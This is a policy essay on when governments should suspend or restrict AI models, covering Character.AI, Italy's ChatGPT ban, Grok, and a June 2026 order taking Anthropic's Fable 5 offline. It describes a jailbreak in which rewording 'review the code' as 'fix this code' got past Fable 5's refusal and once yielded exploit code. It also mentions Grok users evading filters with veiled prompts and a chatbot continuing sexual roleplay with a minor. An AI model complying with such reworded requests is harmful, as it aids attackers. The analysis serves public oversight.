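An age limit suits a product that is dangerous mainly to children. In October 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters created by other users, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children, Nolan (2025) reported. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Diallo (2026) reported in January that Meta had also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, across all its apps worldwide, while it developed a version for them.

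Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the chat itself is the problem, a better content filter is not a real alternative to suspension, because teenagers may be harmed by months of attachment to a character even if it never says anything the filter should block.

The weak point of Character.AI's age limit is working out who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned checks the day after the announcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, says weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age. Its evidence that young people were still getting in is anecdotal, so it doesn't show whether the limit stopped most of the two million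 or very few.

Age checks can also wrongly exclude adults. Suppose a check correctly identifies 90% of two million minors and wrongly classifies 5% of 18 million adults as children. It would leave 200,000 minors in the chats and shut out 900,000 adults. Those adults could prove their age with an identity document, but the company would then hold documents that thieves could target. To estimate how many minors remain, a regulator can open test accounts that behave like a child's and compare the number of accounts the company classes as under 18 with survey estimates.

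An abrupt age limit can also hurt the people it protects. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users had come to depend on the chatbots to cope with difficult periods and experienced the restriction as a loss. They wanted time to adjust and other sources of support, and some also favoured sensible limits for younger users. One user reported that a chatbot continued sexual roleplay after the user said they were underage, which suggests that asking for someone's age achieves little if the answer doesn't change the model's behaviour.

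Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and the company was also fighting lawsuits, so the age limit is not clearly the cause. Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

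People who want to protect children disagree about whether to require age checks. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) argues for making them compulsory. OpenAI already automatically classifies accounts as teenagers' accounts if it estimates that the user is under 18. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective, and favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These lighter measures are worth trying first where the harm comes from particular content. But parental controls depend on parents knowing what is going on, and the attorneys general accuse Character.AI's chatbots of encouraging children to hide content from their parents.

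### Release only to vetted organisations

Under vetted release, a company gives a model only to organisations it has checked. The aim is to let defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers get it. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in less than two months. Anthropic also used an AI model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real but only 62% were confirmed as serious, so the model overstated the danger fairly often.

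The repairs went more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain the open-source projects, and they had patched 75, or 14%. More patches were on the way, since many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A period of vetted access is therefore worth less than the number of discoveries suggests. An authority that orders one should also find out who will do the repairs and who will pay them.

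Vetted release fails when someone who hasn't been approved gets access, as the forum group did on the first day. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such capabilities. With that many on the list, vetting would offer little more protection than a public release with good safeguards.

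One alternative is to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The protection depends on customers submitting only their own code, because a list of flaws in a rival's software would be very useful to an attacker. An inspector could test whether the system enforces this by trying to submit somebody else's code.

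A regulator also needs to know who has access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full use of Astra's cyber abilities. The regulator should have that list, along with logs that identify each user, including contractors. Keeping the list from the public may be sensible, since it would tell attackers whom to target.

Before a model's release, limiting access to vetted users is a narrower measure than a suspension because it gives some people a tool that nobody had. Once the model is public, the same restriction takes it away from nearly everyone, and an official should have to justify it as a suspension.

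### Limits on one line of research

A limit on research is in one respect the most severe of these measures, because it stops people from finding things out, though users may notice nothing. It is meant for cases where a discovery would be dangerous even if the company never released the model that produced it.

On 3 December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and communications-security agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and officials feared that China might steal the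 work (VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). VandeHei added that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

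That argument, like the wider claim that nobody can stop the next model, leaves out that a delay may still help if defenders use it. Here they could use it to replace vulnerable encryption with post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A limit on research could expire then unless the government justified renewing it, although many organisations will take longer to switch.

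But defenders also learn from the research which methods to trust. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme. No production system was affected, and it was much better to learn of the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing its new standards now.

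The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A complete pause would also stop this testing, and a company that can't test a model's code-breaking ability can't know whether the model is safe to release. The reported request for a small, coordinated team is easier to defend because it would keep the tests going while reducing the number of people who could leak the results.

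Compliance is hard to check because a mathematician can study the problems behind encryption without mentioning it, and much of the work looks like ordinary number theory. Inspectors could examine logs and large computing jobs, but only from inside the company. Compliance with an informal request is even harder to check because the request has no published terms, and it gives the company no order to challenge in court.

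### Relying on the company's own monitoring

Under most of these measures, the company runs the safeguard and is the first to know when it fails. It operates the classifier, estimates users' ages and decides which organisations to trust. Anthropic apparently did not stop the forum group before journalists reported it, and OpenAI reacted too slowly in July. The companies also have reasons to play down bad news. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. An official who doubts a company's monitoring might reasonably prefer a suspension, which anyone can check by trying to log in.

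This objection is serious, but it applies to suspensions too. Outsiders can see that an app is off, but not what staff are running inside the company, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. Outsiders can also test many narrower measures without trusting the company. If an inspector sends 300 disguised dangerous requests and the classifier blocks them all, the inspector can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. Real attackers will try things the inspector didn't think of, so inspectors have to keep testing and keep changing the tests.

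A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a function that writes insults, but not for one that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because a determined person can try hundreds of times and may need to succeed only once. In the weapons case, the official should disable the function completely, or suspend the model if the function can't be separated from the rest. In less extreme cases, the official can order the narrower measure and specify in advance what would end it. For example, the function might go offline the same day if more than three of 300 test requests got through or if the company refused to show inspectors its logs, and stay offline until it passed a new test.

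## What earlier bans cost and achieved, and how to weigh cost against risk

If no narrower measure would work, an official still has to decide whether a suspension would do more good than harm. Earlier cases provide some evidence. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. Economists have studied the ChatGPT suspension in some detail, but they disagree about what it cost.

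### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect at once and was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati* (2023). On 31 March OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses.

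OpenAI had already fixed the fault by then, and most of the regulator's objections were to things ChatGPT had done since its launch. A later decision in the same case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), lists problems with the use of personal data to train the model, false statements about real people, and the lack of an age check on a service meant for over-13s.

The Garante's commissioners met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and set their terms six days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, and OpenAI had to complete the first seven before the Garante would lift the ban. OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data for training and show that notice to Italian users. It had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and have false information corrected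 or erased. It also had to change its legal justification for training on users' data and ask Italian users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks.

The product changed modestly, and an outsider could check most of the changes by visiting the website. The age check relied on the age the user typed in. The conditions did not require the model to become more accurate, and the Garante accepted erasure where correction was technically impossible.

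Some Italians bypassed the block in the meantime. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a relative scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day of the ban. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% that week. These figures show that people were looking for ways around the ban, but they don't measure how many ChatGPT users found one.

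The case continued after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company said was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, ThePrint reported. One alleged violation was that OpenAI had not run an information campaign in the Italian media, which was one of the two measures, out of nine, that it could complete after the service returned. A regulator loses much of its leverage once the product is back, so it should make anything it needs a condition of the product's return.

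In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the fine. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's regulator in February 2024, when that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU. The decision rested almost entirely on this procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as ending the only such fine in Europe over generative AI.

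The four-week suspension therefore changed the service, while more than two years of penalty proceedings achieved nothing. Suspension appeals to regulators because a company losing users every day has a strong reason to settle quickly, but the company has the same reason when the regulator is wrong. OpenAI's lawsuit was about the 2024 decision, so the court did not decide whether the suspension had been proportionate.

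### DeepSeek and Grok

In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

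Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but leaves the copies already on people's phones. DeepSeek denied the Garante's authority and so had little reason to negotiate conditions for its return, which left the regulator in a much weaker position than it had been with OpenAI. DeepSeek's main model was also open-weight, so Italians could run a copy on their own hardware or use one through a European host. Unlike most workarounds, this one did not defeat the regulator's purpose, which was to protect personal data, because people who switched to a European copy kept the model without sending their data to China.

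Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, reported on 12 January that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The two governments were trying to stop people from using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. In Italy, OpenAI had cut off access itself, but Indonesia and Malaysia relied on internet providers, which stopped translating Grok's web address into a network location. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that the block failed almost immediately because users could change a setting on their device or turn on a VPN.

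Both blocks ended within about three weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that Malaysia had restored access by 26 January, after X, the social network that carries Grok, agreed to safety measures. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it was restoring access "conditionally". RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that X had committed in writing to preventing misuse, and that the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reports that Grok's developer, xAI, made a more specific promise to the Philippines, saying it would exclude all pornographic content there.

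The product may not have improved much. In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, some photorealistic and several showing celebrities. Users had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new limits worked. The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the images in November. Their complaint concerns how the companies designed and launched Grok, so it does not show that the problem was still going on.

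WIRED's dozens of examples are also far below the January estimate of 6,700 images an hour. The two figures measure different things, but the volume may well have fallen a lot. If it did, the blocks were only one possible cause, because European regulators were pressing xAI at the same time. The governments could have learned more by testing Grok with disguised requests before restoring access.

### What the Italian ban cost

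Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, which appeared while the ban was still in force, compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Its main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install, on a given day. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of doing so fell by about half on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Users who listed none showed no change.

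The daily chance of publishing a release had been only about 2.4%, so halving it among the roughly 960 affiliated Italian developers in the sample meant about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day, for two days. Three other measures of the same developers' activity did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people had lost time finding ways round the block, which fits the quick recovery but is hard to prove.

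A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. They now found no significant effect on overall output. Developers with newer accounts became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 8%, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Developers with older accounts resolved fewer reported bugs and requests, which is more routine work. Beginners may have gained because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty, though Kreitmeir and Raschky concede that it might simply have distracted them.

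The third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite about beginners. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. The Italian total of new projects, code updates and proposed changes fell by 6.4% during the ban. The average Italian developer made about six such contributions a week, so the loss was about one and a half contributions per developer over the four weeks. Contributions from the least experienced quarter of developers fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

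Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies, since four days may be too short to see the effect on a software project. Length can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a drop of about 8% in the first week of the ban, the same week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly looked at whether a developer did anything at all on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did in a week. They also chose different comparison countries and defined beginners and experts differently. Nobody has yet reconciled the results, so an official shouldn't rely on either figure for beginners.

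The two studies also disagree about which other tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. They were probably mistaken, because Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many people switched to it, since the ban hurt projects in programming languages that Copilot supported as much as it hurt other projects.

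The largest estimate of the cost comes from the stock market. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They classed information businesses and professional and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT because it could do or assist with many of their tasks. During the ban, the exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Smaller and younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly.

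A 9% loss is far too large to be explained by four weeks of lost work. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Either investors expected much more regulation to follow, or something else pushed the shares down. Bertomeu and colleagues favour the first explanation because the shares did not bounce back in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If they are right, most of the cost came from uncertainty about what the regulator would do next, and an order that clearly stated its grounds and the conditions for lifting it might have avoided some of that cost.

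*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9% result. It found that during the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the one between share prices because both groups of analysts covered the same companies.

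Bertomeu has criticised the Garante for acting without consulting those affected, saying that regulation should rest on "careful cost-benefit analyses and public input" (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*). A regulator can't consult first in a real emergency, but the Garante's case for urgency was fairly weak because OpenAI had already fixed the leak and the other problems were months old. It could have ordered the same changes with a 30-day deadline and suspended the service only if OpenAI missed it. The Garante's best reply is that waiting would have let OpenAI continue to process people's data unlawfully. These studies measured the ban's costs but not the value of the privacy it protected, so they can't show whether the ban was worthwhile.

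Evidence from Italy's ban is also a poor guide to the cost of a suspension in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and people mostly used it by typing a question and reading the reply. Companies now run models inside their own products and let agents work for hours unattended, so a sudden loss of access would probably do more damage per day, though there are more good models to switch to. A VPN may be less help than it was in Italy. It would not have helped during the 18-day outage in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere. It probably remains true that disruption is worst in the first few days and that an average can hide large losses for a few people.

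### Who pays for a suspension now

The costs fall on four groups, and some of them are easy to count twice.

- Customers lose whatever the model did for them. Many can move to another model within days. People who depend on one ability that the alternatives lack may have nowhere to go.
- Businesses that have built products on the model have to adapt them to another one and test them again. A shop's customer-service bot might take an afternoon, while a hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records may need weeks of checks before it can trust a replacement. Much of this is a one-off cost, and advance notice reduces it.
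- Security defenders lose a tool for finding flaws, while an attacker with a comparable model can keep looking for them.
- The developer loses revenue, and some customers never return. It can at least use the idle chips to train its next model, unless the order forbids that.

An official adding up the cost to society should not count all of the developer's lost revenue. If a customer stops paying the developer $20 a month and pays a rival instead, the rival gains what the developer loses. Society loses because the customer spends time switching and ends up with a worse tool. The developer's loss still matters to fairness, especially if the order turns out to be a mistake and nobody compensates the company.

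### A calculation with invented figures

Let *h* be the harm that a model is expected to do in a month and *c* the benefit that its users get from it. Both need the same unit, so take dollars. Some of the harm would happen anyway through other models, and *s* is that share. Users would also recover some of their benefit elsewhere, and *u* is that share. A suspension then does more good than harm if

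*h*(1 − *s*) > *c*(1 − *u*).

The left side is the harm the suspension prevents, and the right side is the benefit it destroys. Both shares should account for people who get around the block, because some keep benefiting from the model and others keep misusing it.

Suppose a model does $60 million of expected harm a month and gives its users $200 million of benefit. These figures and those in the table are invented.

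| Harm that happens anyway (*s*) | Benefit recovered elsewhere (*u*) | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain from suspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $60m | $200m | −$140m |
| 50% | 90% | $30m | $20m | +$10m |
| 80% | 90% | $12m | $20m | −$8m |
| 80% | 95% | $12m | $10m | +$2m |
| 50% | 80% | $30m | $40m | −$10m |

If no other models were available, the suspension would be a bad mistake. When users can switch to other models, a suspension prevents less harm but also takes away less benefit. In the second row, switching cuts the harm prevented by half and the benefit lost by nine-tenths, so the suspension becomes worthwhile. After that, the result reverses each time *s* or *u* changes enough. If users recover 90% of their benefit, the suspension is worthwhile only if less than two-thirds of the harm would happen anyway.

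The argument that people will just use another model is therefore only half of the calculation. If attackers can easily switch, ordinary customers often can too, in which case the suspension achieves little but also costs little. Switching affects the decision only if *s* and *u* differ. If the two shares are equal, they cancel out, and the question is whether the model does more harm than good.

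A suspension makes most sense if the model is ordinary for everyday uses but has one dangerous ability that its rivals lack, because customers can then switch to a rival without giving attackers another source of that ability. It makes least sense if the model is unusually useful and its dangers are common to other models. The two shares also depend on who the users are. A skilled hacking group will try every model on the market, so *s* may be close to 100%. Someone who wants, on impulse, to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up if the first app refuses.

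Both shares change over time. *u* tends to rise as customers adapt, and *s* rises as rival models catch up. Switching also has a one-off cost. If that cost is $15 million and the starting position is the second row of the table, a one-month suspension gains $10 million before the switching cost and loses $5 million after it. A second month at the same rate would bring the total to a gain of $5 million. But if a rival releases a similar model after the first month and *s* jumps to 80%, the second month loses another $8 million, for a total loss of $13 million. A longer suspension can therefore be better value than a short one, but an official should redo the calculation before extending it.

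The formula compares a suspension only with doing nothing. Suppose that, in the second row, a filter would prevent $24 million of the $30 million in harm and cost users $4 million. Before switching costs, its net benefit would be $20 million, twice that of the suspension.

### A small chance of catastrophe

So far *h* has included only ordinary harm, such as fraud and break-ins. A small chance of disaster can add more expected harm than all of that. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each month that someone uses the model to cause a million deaths. At $10 million per life, which is in the range that American agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The expected loss is then $100 million a month, which raises *h* from $60 million to $160 million.

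In the third row of the table, where 80% of the harm would happen anyway, the suspension now prevents $32 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, so it becomes worthwhile. If the chance is only 1 in a million, *h* is $70 million and the suspension prevents $14 million of harm, which is less than it costs. The suspension breaks even when the chance is 1 in 250,000 a month.

Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. No AI-assisted disaster on this scale has happened, so analysts have to break the path to disaster into steps and guess the probability of each. Somebody has to make a serious attempt that month, the model has to help despite its safeguards, the attacker has to overcome the practical obstacles, and the authorities have to fail to stop it. An analyst who puts each step at 10% gets 1 in 10,000, while one who puts each at 3% gets about 1 in 1.2 million. Their guesses for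 each step differ only about threefold, but their answers differ more than a hundredfold and fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

People also disagree about the size of the loss. If the feared outcome is human extinction, someone who counts the lives of future generations will estimate a loss many thousands of times larger than someone who counts only people alive today. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero justifies almost any order. Sceptics reasonably object that an official could then suspend any product by describing a bad enough disaster. But leaving catastrophe out of the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is also a guess, and for some models probably a worse one.

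The share *s* needs to be estimated separately for catastrophes, because they may have little in common with everyday fraud. Withdrawing the public product does nothing to stop a model from escaping during internal testing, so it prevents none of the expected loss from an escape, however large. If the risk is that the model alone could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, *s* may be close to zero and the suspension prevents nearly all of it. A model may also have rare but enormous benefits, such as preventing a disaster by helping defenders close a flaw in a power grid, and these belong in *c*.

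An official can work out the break-even probability and ask both sides to argue about that, without settling on one estimate herself. The government would have to explain, step by step, why the chance is higher than 1 in 250,000 a month, and the company why it is lower. Tests can inform some of the steps, such as how often the safeguards fail and how much the model helps a beginner. If their estimates still differ widely, a short suspension may be worth some expected loss, provided testers keep access to the model and can use the time to narrow the range.

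## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. By Friday night no customer could use either model.

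### From launch to return

On Thursday evening Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

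Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Both were still running when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

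In the letter, Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone.

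Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. Both the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the company's first changes inadequate, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

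Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public had been without it for about 19 days, more than six times as long as it had been on sale.

### The two accounts

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, published a defence of the order on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised it. Anthropic gave its version in a statement on the night of the order and in a longer post on 30 June. Unnamed people on both sides gave Axios further details.

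| Point in dispute | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A way past the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's full cyber abilities | A narrow bypass that exposed a few simple flaws |
| Whether other models posed the same risk | No, because none had reached the level of Mythos | Yes, rival models could find the same flaws without a bypass |
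| How Anthropic responded | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| What happened before launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" a new executive order on cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Why the order followed | Officials acted reluctantly, after Anthropic would not cooperate | Officials misunderstood, and their standard would halt new releases across the industry |

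Sacks gave a secondhand account, which he introduced as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government.

The best public evidence about the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read the Amazon paper. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the paper, so she is not a fully independent witness. But she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and nobody has published a conflicting description.

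Her account doesn't entirely support Anthropic's. The company said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed involved "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but the researchers had also planted new ones. On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code is closer to what worried the government than the words "fix this code" suggest.

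Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories knew the field well, but Moussouris, who was one of them, says the others had not yet read the Amazon paper, so they were vouching for what other models can do in general.

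The government has not published results that contradict this, though a US official told Axios that it ran its own tests. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. If that evaluation covered the Amazon technique and came before the letter, officials probably had less than a day to do it.

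Nobody seems to dispute that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it left the model up. Accounts differ on whether it also refused to repair the bypass. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's position at the outset was that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The two sources may be describing different hours of the same day. Anthropic thought it was looking at ordinary defensive work, so it was unlikely to offer a repair in the first phone call.

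The most serious allegation, that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, is also the least substantiated. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. The two sides had argued about China a couple of weeks earlier, when the White House threatened export controls because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat.

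### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would work against other techniques. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

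Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no new rate to compare with the 5% of sessions at launch. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had become worse at coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Moussouris had predicted in June that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it did, because debugging is a large part of defensive work.

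Anthropic still intends to allow that kind of work. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists secure coding, patching and incident response among the permitted uses, so a blocked request to repair a program is usually a mistake that better training could reduce. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's system to find its weak points. The company concedes that this is routine professional work but says it will keep blocking it until there are better ways to limit it to trusted users.

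Anthropic also promised the government that it would give designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. These promises address the complaint that Anthropic had not taken the government seriously, and they could help officials find the next problem before a launch, but they have little to do with the Amazon technique.

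It is hard to tell which of these changes ended the suspension. Miller noted at the time that it was not immediately clear why officials had withdrawn the controls. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Sacks gave the clearest public condition for lifting the restriction in a post on X, where he wrote that the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But Sacks was an adviser who did not sign the order, so a company can't base its plans on his post, and a judge would have trouble holding the government to it.

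### What the order required and what it did

The letter's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. Amodei called Lutnick back on the Friday night after realising that the letter would in practice force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If that is right, Lutnick intended the shutdown, rather than it resulting from hasty drafting or an overreaction by Anthropic's lawyers, and the order should be judged as a suspension for everyone.

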